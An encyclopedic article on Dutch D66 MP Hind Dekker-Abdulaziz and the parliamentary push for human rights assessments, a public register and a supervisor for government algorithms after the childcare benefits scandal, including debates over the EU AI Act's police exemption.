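# Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz and parliamentary oversight of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands

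## Who Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz is, and why Dutch politicians turned to algorithms

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz is a Dutch politician of Democrats 66 (D66), a liberal party. From January 2022 to December 2023 she sat in the House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer), the 150-seat lower house of the Dutch parliament, and spoke for her party on digital affairs. Much of her work concerned the algorithms that government bodies use in decisions about citizens. Dutch politicians use the word "algorithm" broadly, for anything from a simple decision tree to self-learning AI.

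Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz was born in Iraq on 28 September 1981. She came to the Netherlands as a refugee from the Gulf War and later became a municipal councillor in Utrecht. D66 put her 28th on its list for the March 2021 general election. The party won 24 seats, and her 7,806 personal votes were not enough to win her one. A seat opened up when Hans Vijlbrief left the House to join prime minister Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet. She took the oath on 25 January 2022, a week later than planned because of quarantine, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Beëdiging van mevrouw Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66)*. In the parliamentary year 2022–2023 the Digital Affairs committee elected her vice-chair, as the Speaker announced in the Tweede Kamer's *Regeling van werkzaamheden*.

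In the November 2023 election she was 46th on D66's list, and the party fell to nine seats. The House said goodbye to its departing members on 5 December and the new House took its seats the next day, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van de Kamer in oude samenstelling* (2023). Her membership had lasted a little over 22 months. The Speaker called her the "digital conscience" of the House in the farewell address and recalled that she had tabled its first motion written by AI (Tweede Kamer, *Toespraak Voorzitter*, 2023).

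She appears to have held no national office in digital policy since, but she has taught municipal councillors about algorithms. Her slides, *Digitalisering in de gemeenteraad*, explain what to watch for and use Utrecht's postcode policy for primary schools as one of the cases. They are undated but refer to government news from January 2024. The "Dekker" who signs papers as chair of the Digital Affairs committee in 2026 is a different person, Ralf Dekker of the party Forum for Democracy, whom the House of Representatives' *Digital Affairs* page lists as chair.

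### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state reimburses parents for part of the cost of formal childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), investigated it. A branch of the tax authority called Toeslagen grants the benefit, pays it out, claims it back and checks that parents follow the rules. In 2013 Toeslagen began using a computer system, the risk classification model, to score each new application or change for the risk that it contained errors and select which ones an official should handle manually.

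Nationality was a direct input to that score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study based on government and AP documents, describes a parameter in the model that read "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". People without Dutch nationality received higher scores. The model also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number. The government later counted this as a use of nationality too, probably because people who move to the Netherlands get their number later in life than those born there. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning it adjusted its risk profiles from experience without a programmer writing the change. An official who received a selected file could not see which facts had produced the score.

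Officials and rules determined what happened next. According to Amnesty International, when the model selected parents, Toeslagen suspended their benefits and investigated them. Officials asked for more evidence, but often didn't answer when parents asked which document was missing or which information was wrong. A missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own contribution could be enough for an accusation of fraud. Parents then had to repay large sums immediately and all at once. Families ended up in debt, some lost their homes, and some marriages broke up. The tax authority had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave it a reason to recover as much as it could, even when an accusation was wrong.

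Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers. Most came from low-income families, and the accusations hit ethnic minorities disproportionately, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) summarises.

The algorithm explains only part of this, and it is hard to tell how much. It made officials more likely to pick up the files of people without a Dutch passport, but parents had to repay years of benefit over a signature because of harsh legislation and officials' rigid reading of it. A parent picked at random without the model would have faced the same demand, and under a milder law Toeslagen would still have picked foreign nationals more often. Amnesty itself treats the model as a small but important part of the affair and does not trace all the harm to discrimination. Even after several investigations,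 there was too little information on what selection by the model had meant in practice, and researchers began a further study to find out whether officials had treated the selected applicants more harshly.

The official inquiries had started in April 2017, when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received a tip that Toeslagen might be processing applicants' dual nationality and opened an investigation. In July 2020 it concluded that Toeslagen had used nationality in a discriminatory way, including in its risk model. Alexandra van Huffelen, the D66 state secretary (junior minister) then responsible for benefits, accepted those conclusions, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) confirms. Toeslagen had already removed the nationality indicator from the model in July 2018. It stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle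 a growing number of objections and complaints, and shut it down permanently in July 2020 because the model did not comply with European privacy law.

A committee of the House examined the whole affair, including its harsh rules and ignored warnings, and published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") on 17 December 2020. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, the same day the prime minister sent the House the government's response.

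*Xenophobic Machines* appeared nine months later. Amnesty found that the tax authority had never assessed the model's human rights risks before using it, and that supervision had failed because it was fragmented and the supervisors could not see how the system worked. Amnesty called for compensation, a ban on nationality and ethnicity data in risk scoring by law enforcement, and an end to the use of self-learning algorithms in government decisions with a major impact on people. Its other recommendations were a mandatory human rights assessment, a public register of government algorithms and independent oversight, which are close to what Dekker-Abdulaziz would press for in the House.

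### How a motion works, and what D66 had done with it

A motion is a short text in which the House asks the government to do something. It is not legally binding, even when the House adopts it. Members usually discuss the subject with ministers in a longer committee debate first, then read out their motions in a short plenary follow-up, now called a two-minute debate after the speaking time. The House considers a motion only if at least five members support it. The count can be close, and in May 2019 the Speaker remarked with relief that a fifth member had just walked in, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale Overheid*.

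The minister then advises the House on the motion, and can leave the judgment to the House, advise against the motion, or "take it over", which means promising to carry it out without a vote. Ministers also often ask the member to hold the motion, which means postponing the vote, usually because a letter on the subject is on its way. The member decides whether to agree.

In June 2018 Kees Verhoeven, then D66's spokesperson on digital affairs, and two members of other parties proposed a motion asking the government to strive to publish the workings and source code of algorithms with a considerable impact on citizens. Where secrecy was necessary, they wanted a technical audit for discrimination, with a public result. Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, objected that dishonest taxpayers could exploit a risk analysis once they knew its formula. He added that publishing every algorithm,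 including simple ones, would take a great deal of work. He offered a letter and possibly some kind of quality test, and Verhoeven agreed to put the motion on hold, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*. In the same debate the minister took over three motions by other members.

A year later, Verhoeven was less patient, and on 29 May 2019 he tabled a new motion with Harry van der Molen of the Christian Democrats (CDA). In *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen*, Verhoeven and Van der Molen (2019) asked for a guideline on government algorithms that could seriously affect civil rights, with an impact analysis of both the algorithm and its data. They also asked for a proposal on supervision, the idea later debated as the "algorithm watchdog". According to the Dutch IT news site Computable, Verhoeven told the press that he wanted a supervisor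 who could sometimes say no because the chance of discrimination was too great.

Raymond Knops, the state secretary for the interior, found the motion very sympathetic but asked the two to hold it until after the summer, when his letter would be ready. Verhoeven complained that government was quick to add algorithms to its systems but slow to bring them under control, and that this would be the third motion he had held. The Speaker pressed Knops for a formal judgment on the motion, and Knops advised against it. Verhoeven then held the motion briefly, as the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale Overheid* (2019) shows, but brought it to a vote on 18 June. The House adopted it with the votes of ten parties, from the Socialist Party (SP) on the left to the PVV on the far right, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid* (2019). The coalition split, with D66 and the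 CDA voting in favour and the conservative-liberal VVD and the ChristenUnie voting against. In September Verhoeven and Van der Molen asked for the supervision plan to include a duty to report far-reaching algorithms.

So a clear majority already wanted supervision of government algorithms a year and a half before the benefits scandal brought down the cabinet. The scandal made the demand more urgent and gave its supporters victims to point to.

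### The Klaver motion and the government's freedom

In January 2021, during the debate on the scandal, Jesse Klaver, the leader of GroenLinks (the green left), tabled a motion on data about people's origins. The House adopted it together with a related motion by Lilian Marijnissen of the SP. The government had to find out where its organisations used nationality, ethnicity or place of birth in risk models and other processing. Where the use was unlawful or improper, they had to stop it, clean up the data and, if necessary, inform the people concerned. Later that year, Klaver and the Labour leader Liliane Ploumen tabled a broader motion to end the use of discriminatory algorithms as soon as possible. Computable reported that only the PVV, Forum for Democracy and JA21 voted against it.

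After the vote on the January motions, the government still had room to decide what they would mean in practice. Each ministry drew up its own plan and schedule. Sixteen months later, the social affairs ministry had finished, and 56 of 63 organisations at the justice ministry had completed their review. The ministries of economic affairs and agriculture had checked 13 of their 26 units and found no unlawful or improper use. The military police expected to need until 2023. These figures come from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022), a progress letter by Van Huffelen, who had by then moved to the interior ministry. The government allowed organisations to keep using data on origin if they had an objective justification, and the organisations did the checking themselves.

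A minister can also act on a motion that the House has rejected. Stephan van Baarle of the party DENK had asked for an external check on the results of this clean-up, and the House voted his motion down. Van Huffelen wrote that she would explore such a check with the government's audit service anyway. The vote on a motion therefore does not determine what the government does about it, so a list of votes is a poor measure of what a member achieved.

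### What Dekker-Abdulaziz inherited

Verhoeven did not return after the election of March 2021, as Computable noted. The new House had a permanent committee for Digital Affairs, which he had long wanted, and Lisa van Ginneken took up the subject there for D66. On 24 November 2021 she debated the EU AI Act, then still a proposal, with Stef Blok, the minister of economic affairs. The regulation sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2021), Van Ginneken argued that no high-risk system should be used before passing a mandatory human rights test. She asked why the proposal contained no such test, and whether the Dutch government should already start testing its own systems. An official Dutch test of this kind, the IAMA, already existed but was voluntary. She also reminded Blok of the watchdog that D66 and the CDA had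 called for, and asked when the national government would get a register of its algorithms, given that the House had adopted the Klaver motion in January.

Blok was not persuaded. He answered that nobody in the EU may violate human rights in any case, and that sorting systems by risk, with the heaviest checks for the highest risk, was the only workable way to apply so broad a principle. He saw no obvious reason to add national tests to the European ones. He also thought a register of all algorithms would be unworkable, since even an online mortgage calculator is an algorithm. In his view, the worries were really about autonomous and self-learning systems.

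The benefits model is hard to reconcile with that last point. It had self-learning parts, but the nationality indicator was a plain yes-or-no field that could have done the same harm in a simple spreadsheet formula. If the aim is to prevent a repetition, a system's effect on people matters more than its complexity. Blok's practical objection still stands, because somebody has to decide which algorithms are serious enough to test and register.

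Three weeks after that debate, on 15 December 2021, the VVD, D66, the CDA and the ChristenUnie presented their coalition agreement. They promised legislation under which algorithms would be checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and an algorithm supervisor would oversee this. D66's demand for a watchdog was now government policy, though the agreement did not specify the supervisor's powers. Van Huffelen became the state secretary in charge of digitalisation in the new cabinet. Dekker-Abdulaziz arrived at the end of January and joined Van Ginneken in the Digital Affairs committee. She now had to hold Van Huffelen to these promises, a fellow D66 member who had spent the previous two years dealing with the benefits scandal.

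## Human rights assessments and public registration of government algorithms

Two months after taking her seat, Dekker-Abdulaziz signed a motion to make the IAMA (Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes) compulsory for government algorithms. The IAMA is a long questionnaire that a public body works through before it starts using an algorithm. Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry, which published it in 2021. European privacy law already required a data protection impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) describes the IAMA as an adaptation of that assessment to a broader range of rights.

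### What an IAMA asks

The people who want the algorithm answer the questions in writing with colleagues who can challenge them, such as a lawyer, a data scientist and someone who knows the daily work.

The questions come in four parts, and the first is about the reason for using an algorithm. The team describes the problem it wants to solve, the public values involved, the law that permits the algorithm and the person responsible for it. Van Huffelen told the House that the assessment begins with the question of whether an algorithm is needed at all, according to the Tweede Kamer. The second part covers where the data come from, whether they contain an old bias, how often the algorithm is wrong and whether anyone can explain its results. The third part covers what officials do with the output, whether they can depart from it, what citizens hear about the algorithm and who checks later that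 it still works.

The fourth part deals with fundamental rights and resembles the reasoning of a court. The team names each right that the algorithm affects, looks up any specific law on it and estimates how serious the infringement is. It then asks what the algorithm is meant to achieve, whether it helps to achieve that, and whether something less harmful would work equally well. Finally, the team decides whether the goal is important enough to justify the remaining infringement.

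A hypothetical city has 10,000 people on welfare and can check 500 of them a year for fraud or mistakes. It wants to use a model to choose them. Random checks find something wrong in 10% of files, so 500 would turn up 50 cases. In a trial, checks on the people the model chooses turn up 75.

In part one, the team must explain why it wants a model, and somebody may point out that most mistakes come from a confusing form. In part two, the data scientist reports that the model learned from past investigations, which show whom officials suspected rather than who made mistakes. The model also uses a note on how well someone speaks Dutch. In part three, the team finds that officials see a high score but not the reasons for it.

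People with poor Dutch are a fifth of the city's recipients but half of the 500 people selected, which makes them about four times as likely as other recipients to face an investigation. Of the 250 selected people with poor Dutch, 25 have something wrong in their file, the same number that random checks would have found. The other 250 people account for the remaining 50 cases, so the model is useful only for selecting among recipients with better Dutch. The city could drop the language note, fix the form first, or give up the model.

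The IAMA has no pass mark, and the city decides for itself what to conclude. A team that sees nothing wrong with the language note can record that and proceed. Even willing teams find the work difficult. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), a study of privacy professionals, at least two of whom had used the IAMA, found that the difficulty of measuring human rights risks was a particular concern. One participant also worried that assessing fundamental rights meant intruding on another team's work.

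### What an entry in the Algorithm Register shows

Van Huffelen opened the Algorithm Register, which is meant for people outside government, on 21 December 2022. The House had already adopted a motion by Klaver asking for a register and another by Laurens Dassen of Volt, a pro-European party, asking for it to be compulsory. The Ministerie van BZK's *Stand van zaken Algoritmeregister* (2022), her letter on the launch, explains that public bodies describe their algorithms in a common format. An entry gives, for example, the algorithm's purpose and impact and whether the organisation carried out a risk analysis before using it. It also has a field for a human rights assessment. The organisations are responsible for what they publish and may leave things out for reasons such as criminal investigation, defence or intelligence work.

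A journalist could learn from the invented city's entry that the model exists, what it is for and whether the city had done an IAMA, but a welfare recipient could not learn whether the model had picked out their file. The entry might also not explain how the model works. Evert Jan Slootweg of the CDA complained in February 2023 that many entries still had no clear description of this. Van Huffelen acknowledged that the Register was mainly for researchers and interest groups, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer. Barbara Kathmann of Labour (PvdA) wanted to go further and asked the government to look into teams of experts with full, confidential access to an algorithm, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*.

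### The motion with Bouchallikh

Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks raised the assessment in a committee debate on 22 March 2022. She called the government's planned guidance document far too noncommittal and supported Amnesty's proposal for a compulsory, binding test, according to the Tweede Kamer. A week later she tabled a motion co-signed by Dekker-Abdulaziz, no. 835 in the House's file on information technology (26 643). In *Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz (2022) asked the government to require the assessment before any use of algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. They also wanted public bodies to publish the assessments where possible.

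Only Bouchallikh spoke for the motion in the two-minute debate of 29 March. Dekker-Abdulaziz did not speak. Van Huffelen left the judgment to the House, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (2022). The House adopted the motion on 5 April 2022. All four coalition parties and most of the opposition voted for it, and only the SGP (a small orthodox Protestant party), JA21, the PVV and Forum for Democracy voted against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit* (2022). The motion is easy to confuse with one of 30 June 2022, in which Bouchallikh, Van Baarle and Van Raan asked for an independent investigation into whether any public body, national or local, still used discriminatory algorithms.

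Renske Leijten of the SP had proposed a much tougher motion in the March debate, which Bouchallikh also signed. It asked the government to stop risk profiling people without a specific suspicion until it had cleaned up its contaminated data and carried out the human rights test. Van Huffelen thought this went too far because it would disrupt so much of the government's work. D66 voted against the motion, and the House rejected it. In the same round, D66 supported Van Baarle's failed motion for an external check on the clean-up, and another, which passed, to spread a guide to non-discriminatory design among companies. D66 therefore supported testing algorithms before use, but not pausing existing ones until they had been tested. This matters for people already subject to those systems, because the motion with Bouchallikh asks for an assessment "prior to" use and does not mention algorithms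 already running.

The government responded six months later, in a letter of 7 October 2022. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties agreed that a compulsory assessment was desirable and promised to study how to introduce one. But it wanted to consider this alongside the EU AI Act, whose draft contained a compulsory risk analysis similar to the IAMA. In the meantime, Van Huffelen would arrange with the ministries to carry out an IAMA, or a similar assessment, for ICT projects with high-risk algorithms. She would also ask about 20 public bodies to do one and offer expertise and money to those that couldn't do it themselves, according to the Ministerie van BZK's *Overzicht acties moties*. The same plan allowed about two years for giving the Register a legal basis.

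### The debate of February 2023

When the Digital Affairs committee discussed government algorithms on 15 February 2023, the Register was eight weeks old and listed 109 algorithms. Central government had registered fewer than 30, although ministries had themselves reported at least 86 to the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which audits central government. The Court's list was two years old, so some of those algorithms may have gone out of use.

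Bouchallikh said that no human rights assessments had taken place, and asked how that was possible after the House's vote. Van Huffelen replied that there had been many, for instance at the tax authority, the agency that collects fines (CJIB), municipalities and provinces, but that organisations had not yet entered them all in the Register. Both may have been right, because by Van Huffelen's account Bouchallikh was relying on what the Register showed. It is hard to say more because the assessments were not available to read, although the House had also asked for them to be published "where possible".

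In her own speech, Dekker-Abdulaziz said that algorithms save time and make government more efficient, but carry risks when officials use them badly, and that everyone in the room knew examples of this. She said politicians should set the conditions for their use and make sure somebody supervises them. She thought the Register was a good start and wanted it to be compulsory for central government, but warned that trying to include everything would leave people with more data than they could manage. She suggested that specialist supervisors could continue to monitor algorithms in their own sectors. She was disappointed that so few parts of government took part voluntarily, particularly while high-risk algorithms were still in use.

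On her third subject, data collection, she called the government a greedy collector that sometimes gathers information it doesn't need for its tasks. She cited the Court of Audit's finding that the police still collected more data than their calculations required. She joined Bouchallikh's questions about the human rights test without adding any of her own.

Van Huffelen had promised to urge the other ministers to fill the Register. During Van Huffelen's answer, Dekker-Abdulaziz said that D66 would rather oblige them to do so, and asked whether that could happen before the AI Act or at least alongside it. Van Huffelen agreed that registration should become compulsory, but said that legislation takes time. Dekker-Abdulaziz then asked for a deadline, such as 1 May or 1 January, because otherwise Van Huffelen would be left waiting. Van Huffelen replied that central government should have the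 Register filled by the end of 2023.

Dekker-Abdulaziz and Leijten were the committee's rapporteurs on the clean-up of discriminatory data. Leijten objected to the government's audit service checking the clean-up, because the service had advised on government systems. Van Huffelen accepted that the two rapporteurs would propose another candidate.

### Access to personal data

The Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in *Algoritmes getoetst* (May 2022), and only three met all its basic requirements. A common failing was that too many people could access the data. In a motion of 28 March 2023 (*Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 26 643, no. 985), Dekker-Abdulaziz cited the finding that access management was inadequate for six of the nine. She asked for a compulsory advance check whenever government collects or processes personal data, so that only the people who need the data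 can see them. When Leijten asked whether this would also apply to the national population register, Dekker-Abdulaziz said that as far as D66 was concerned it would.

Van Huffelen accepted the motion because she saw it as support for existing policy. Privacy law and the government's own security standard already required strict access control. Dekker-Abdulaziz nodded, and there was no vote.

The rules were already in force when the Court found the six failures, and the motion stated that officials made too little use of the checks they already had. A promise to continue existing policy does not obviously fix either problem.

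### The motion of June 2023

In the same March debate, Van Baarle and Kathmann asked the government to define high-risk algorithms, list all those in use and oblige public bodies to register them before the end of the year, whatever happened to the AI Act. Van Huffelen advised against both motions and preferred to start on a voluntary basis. Van Baarle said he was fed up with handbooks and referrals to other documents.

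Eleven weeks later, Dekker-Abdulaziz made a similar but more modest request. During a debate on 13 June about the ministries' annual reports, Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) observed in *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz* (36 360 VI, no. 14) that officials still made little use of the Register and the IAMA. She asked the government to register all new high-risk algorithms in central government and subject each of them to an IAMA. She also asked that every ministry report to the House once a year on its progress in registering new and existing algorithms.

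The House adopted the motion on 20 June 2023. D66, the VVD, the CDA, the ChristenUnie, the SP, GroenLinks, the PvdA, the Party for the Animals, Volt, DENK, BIJ1, the SGP, the farmers' party BBB, Fractie Den Haan and the independent member Nilüfer Gündoğan voted for it. JA21, the PVV, Forum for Democracy and Groep Van Haga voted against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Jaarverslagen en slotwetten BZK, EZK en JenV 2022 inzake digitalisering* (2023). The SGP had opposed the 2022 motion, and Groep Van Haga had supported it.

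Computable reported that the government now had to register these algorithms, though the motion was not binding. The motion was also narrower than the 2022 one. It left out municipalities, where much welfare work takes place, and covered only new algorithms classed as high-risk. For existing algorithms, it asked only for progress reports on registration. Unlike the 2022 motion, however, it gave the House something to check every year.

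### Was it reasonable to wait for the AI Act?

Van Huffelen argued for waiting because many algorithms used in the Netherlands come from abroad, so one European definition of high risk would work better than a Dutch one. The ministry also wanted to avoid overlapping duties, since the draft Act contained its own public database. Dekker-Abdulaziz partly agreed. In March she asked Van Baarle whether the definition shouldn't at least match the European one, so that the Netherlands would not invent something different. Van Baarle answered that the draft Act relied on a list of sectors, and he doubted that such a list would catch all discrimination.

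The European argument is a good one for rules about how companies build and sell algorithms, but it is weaker for registration, because an entry in the Register only describes an algorithm and officials can correct it if the definition changes. The government also had a working definition in the draft Act, which in October 2022 it had planned to use to decide which ICT projects needed an IAMA. It could have used the same draft for a provisional duty to register. Marieke Koekkoek of Volt had suggested how to do this by law, with a short framework provision straight away and the details later in a government decree.

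If the government had acted at once, each ministry might have decided for itself what counted as high-risk. Leijten had complained that this was happening in the clean-up of discriminatory data. That risk was a reason to issue a provisional definition, but Van Huffelen had advised against the motion that asked for one. The delay was also long. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems, more than three years after the March debate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties to December 2027 at the latest.

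### What followed

Van Huffelen had expected registration to become compulsory in 2024 at the earliest, but it remained voluntary that year. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, published by the Court of Audit in October 2024, counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. Only about 5 percent of them were in the public Register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use. These figures do not directly measure compliance with the June 2023 motion, because many of the systems were experiments or internal tools that were clearly not high-risk.

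On 20 February 2025, Doğukan Ergin of DENK tabled a motion asking for a list of all algorithms that select people, where the selection can have consequences without meaningful human intervention (Tweede Kamer, 2025). Two years earlier, Van Baarle had asked Van Huffelen a similar question about automated decisions, and she could not give a number.

The AI Act has its own compulsory assessment. According to *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), Article 27 requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk AI system, and requires the same of all users of certain other kinds of system. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, who may suffer harm and what kind, how people will supervise it, and what will happen if things go wrong. Public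 bodies must generally put a summary of the findings in the European database, which partly meets the 2022 motion's call for publication.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* argues that Article 27 addresses the impact on fundamental rights only indirectly, through facts about the system's use. The IAMA is more direct, because it makes a team name each right and justify the infringement. The two can coexist. Van Huffelen told the House that the Netherlands could choose its own form of assessment under the Act, and *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), which cites the IAMA, also leaves room for guidelines written by people working in a particular field.

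The Act and the 2022 motion differ more in scope. The Act applies to AI systems, which it defines to exclude software that only follows rules written by people. If the hypothetical city trains a model on old fraud files, Article 27 covers it. If an official instead writes a list of points by hand, with two extra points for poor Dutch, the city may select the same 500 people without an assessment under the Act. The motion would have required an assessment in both cases.

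## The algorithm supervisor and the police exemption in the EU AI Act

Public bodies write their own assessments and register entries, so somebody else has to check them. In the winter of 2022–2023 Dekker-Abdulaziz tried to find out what checking powers the promised algorithm supervisor would have. She also tried to change a part of the draft EU AI Act that kept police systems out of a European register.

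### What the government set up at the AP

Van Huffelen sent the House her design for the algorithm supervisor on 22 December 2022, the day after the Algorithm Register opened. According to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Inrichtingsnota algoritmetoezichthouder* (2022), the extra work would go to the AP, which already enforced privacy law, rather than to a new organisation. The AP would start this work in January 2023. The budget for it was 1 million euros in 2023, 2 million in 2024, 3 million in 2025 and 3.6 million a year from 2026.

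The AP had to pursue three goals with this money. The first was to collect and analyse signs of cross-sector risks, with special attention to discrimination and a lack of transparency, and share what it learned. The second was to help other supervisors work together. The third was to work with them on a common explanation of the rules, so that a small municipality or a start-up could find out how to comply.

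None of these goals involves inspecting an algorithm or ordering anyone to stop using one. Van Huffelen wanted to decide later which powers the supervisor needed, because they might require a new law and the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. She listed possible future tasks, such as checking whether public bodies had carried out their human rights assessments and filled the Register.

The design was modest partly because many supervisors already dealt with algorithms in their own fields. The financial markets authority (AFM), for example, monitors algorithms on the capital markets, and the health inspectorate monitors those in medical care. Judging a hospital's algorithm takes medical knowledge, and many of the experts the ministry consulted thought no single body could supervise everything. They also saw little use in a new complaints desk, since citizens already had too many. In 2019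 the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners had found no gaps in supervisors' legal powers over government algorithms and advised against a separate supervisor for the time being.

The benefits scandal partly supports that advice. The AP already had the power to investigate Toeslagen, but did not use it until the risk model had been running for about four years. Earlier warning might have helped those parents more than an extra power to impose fines. But a warning only helps if somebody acts on it, and under the note that was up to supervisors with their own powers.

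### The dispute over its powers

In the two-minute debate of 30 November 2022, three weeks before the note came out, Dekker-Abdulaziz asked which algorithms the watchdog would cover, naming those of the police, big tech and the tax authority. Van Huffelen answered that the AP supervised the processing of personal data at the police and the tax authority, including in algorithms. Dekker-Abdulaziz said she knew that and was asking whether the watchdog would supervise algorithms. Van Huffelen replied that of course the algorithm supervisor would supervise algorithms. The chair then closed the debate without Van Huffelen having addressed big tech, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Telecomraad 6 december 2022* (2022).

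In the committee debate of 15 February 2023, she described a narrower role for the supervisor, saying D66 assumed it would deal only with central government, not with companies or municipalities. This assumption is hard to reconcile with her earlier question about big tech. It was also a misreading of the note, which covered risks in every part of society.

She also asked whether the AP would be a consultative body or a supervisor that carried out checks, and whether it could act before something went wrong or only afterwards. She wanted to know how much authority it would have over the sector supervisors, and how fines fitted with the three goals.

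Other members had already formed a view of the algorithm supervisor. Van Baarle of DENK called it a supervisor that does not supervise. He wanted one that went into organisations every day and told them to open their drawers and computers. Slootweg of the CDA thought it was perhaps closer to a centre of expertise, and Leijten of the SP enthusiastically adopted the phrase. Leijten suggested that the Court of Audit might be a more logical choice, because its staff actually look inside algorithms. Slootweg preferred to leave the supervisor where it was and give it stronger powers.

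Van Huffelen denied that the AP lacked enforcement powers. She said it had two roles. As the privacy supervisor, it could investigate any algorithm that processed personal data and impose fines, and it had already fined the tax authority. Its second role was to develop common standards with other supervisors, and there was no legal basis yet for supervising algorithms more widely. Kathmann of Labour asked what the AP could do if another supervisor refused to cooperate. Van Huffelen could only say that the supervisors had agreed to work on the standards together.

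Van Huffelen answered Dekker-Abdulaziz's question about preventive action most clearly when Slootweg asked whether a new algorithm would have to be checked by the AP first. She said it would not, and that the supervisor would probably not get that role later either. She expected the AI Act to require a check before a high-risk system came into use, but the Netherlands had yet to appoint the bodies responsible, as the record of the Tweede Kamer shows.

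Leijten objected that the AP could not check whether an algorithm was safe or respected human rights, and could not take one out of use. The last part was an exaggeration, since European privacy law lets a data protection authority ban the processing of personal data, which can stop an algorithm. But she was right that the powers to fine and investigate that Van Huffelen described came from privacy law, so the AP would have had them without any algorithm supervisor.

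Besides the 1 million euros for the new tasks, the AP received 2.61 million euros a year from 2023 to strengthen its ordinary privacy supervision of algorithms. In the first year, the government therefore spent more on the older role, which, unlike the new one, came with powers.

How much this matters depends on the algorithm. A welfare model that scores people by name clearly processes personal data, so the AP can investigate it. A police model might instead use the number of burglaries in each street to forecast where to send patrols. Residents may notice far more police checks, but a forecast about a street is not obviously personal data, so it is harder for the AP to intervene under privacy law.

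On 28 March 2023 Leijten tabled a motion to close the gap, asking the government to organise and equip the AP to supervise the operation, use and content of algorithms (Leijten, 2023, *Motie van het lid Leijten*, 26 643, no. 988). The House rejected it on 4 April. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023), the SP, GroenLinks, the PvdA, DENK, Volt and several others voted in favour, but all four coalition parties voted against. These included D66 and the CDA, whose own member had compared the supervisor to a centre of expertise.

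In 2023 D66 voted against giving the watchdog wider powers. This is a little surprising, given that the party had wanted a watchdog since 2019 and given the questions Dekker-Abdulaziz had asked in February. The motion's wording may have been one reason. It began by stating that the AP was no algorithm supervisor, so a coalition party that voted for it would have been agreeing that the government had not delivered what the coalition agreement promised. D66 may also have preferred to wait for the powers in the AI Act.

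### The motion on police systems

Dekker-Abdulaziz had been asking the government to push for a stricter AI Act since the spring of 2022. In a debate on 31 May she argued for a broad definition of AI and said that systems which decide about people's lives should count as high-risk. She also wanted the Act to include a human rights test and a register. The draft required a conformity assessment to check that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. According to the Tweede Kamer, she asked that only an independent organisation be allowed to carry it out. Under the final Act, developers instead carry out this assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk systems, which leaves more for supervisors to do afterwards.

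By November the draft also required public bodies to register the high-risk systems they used. The Netherlands had pushed for this because the original duty covered only providers, who develop a system or put it on the market. But the draft exempted law enforcement, even though it classed many police systems as high-risk.

On 30 November 2022 Dekker-Abdulaziz, with Leijten and Don Ceder of the ChristenUnie, tabled a motion against the exemption. In *Motie van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz c.s.*, Dekker-Abdulaziz, Leijten and Ceder (2022) asked the cabinet to argue in the Telecom Council for registering all high-risk government AI and publishing it in an accessible way. They also wanted the exemptions in draft Articles 51 and 29(5a) deleted. The motion is no. 985 in the House's file on the Telecom Council (21 501-33). Her March 2023 motion on access to personal data is also no. 985, but in a different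 file.

Micky Adriaansens, the minister of economic affairs, advised against it. Investigators sometimes develop a model for a particular case, she said, and criminals who learned about it could adapt and make the investigation impossible. She agreed with D66 that the exemption should be no wider than necessary. The cabinet had argued that it should apply only where secrecy was needed to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences, and only for as long as that need lasted. The police would still have to register a system once the investigation was over and the system was no longer in use.

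Dekker-Abdulaziz answered that the police are always enforcing the law, so she could not see what the limit excluded. She asked for one example where the exemption should apply and one where it shouldn't. Adriaansens had no examples ready and said this was a matter for the justice ministry.

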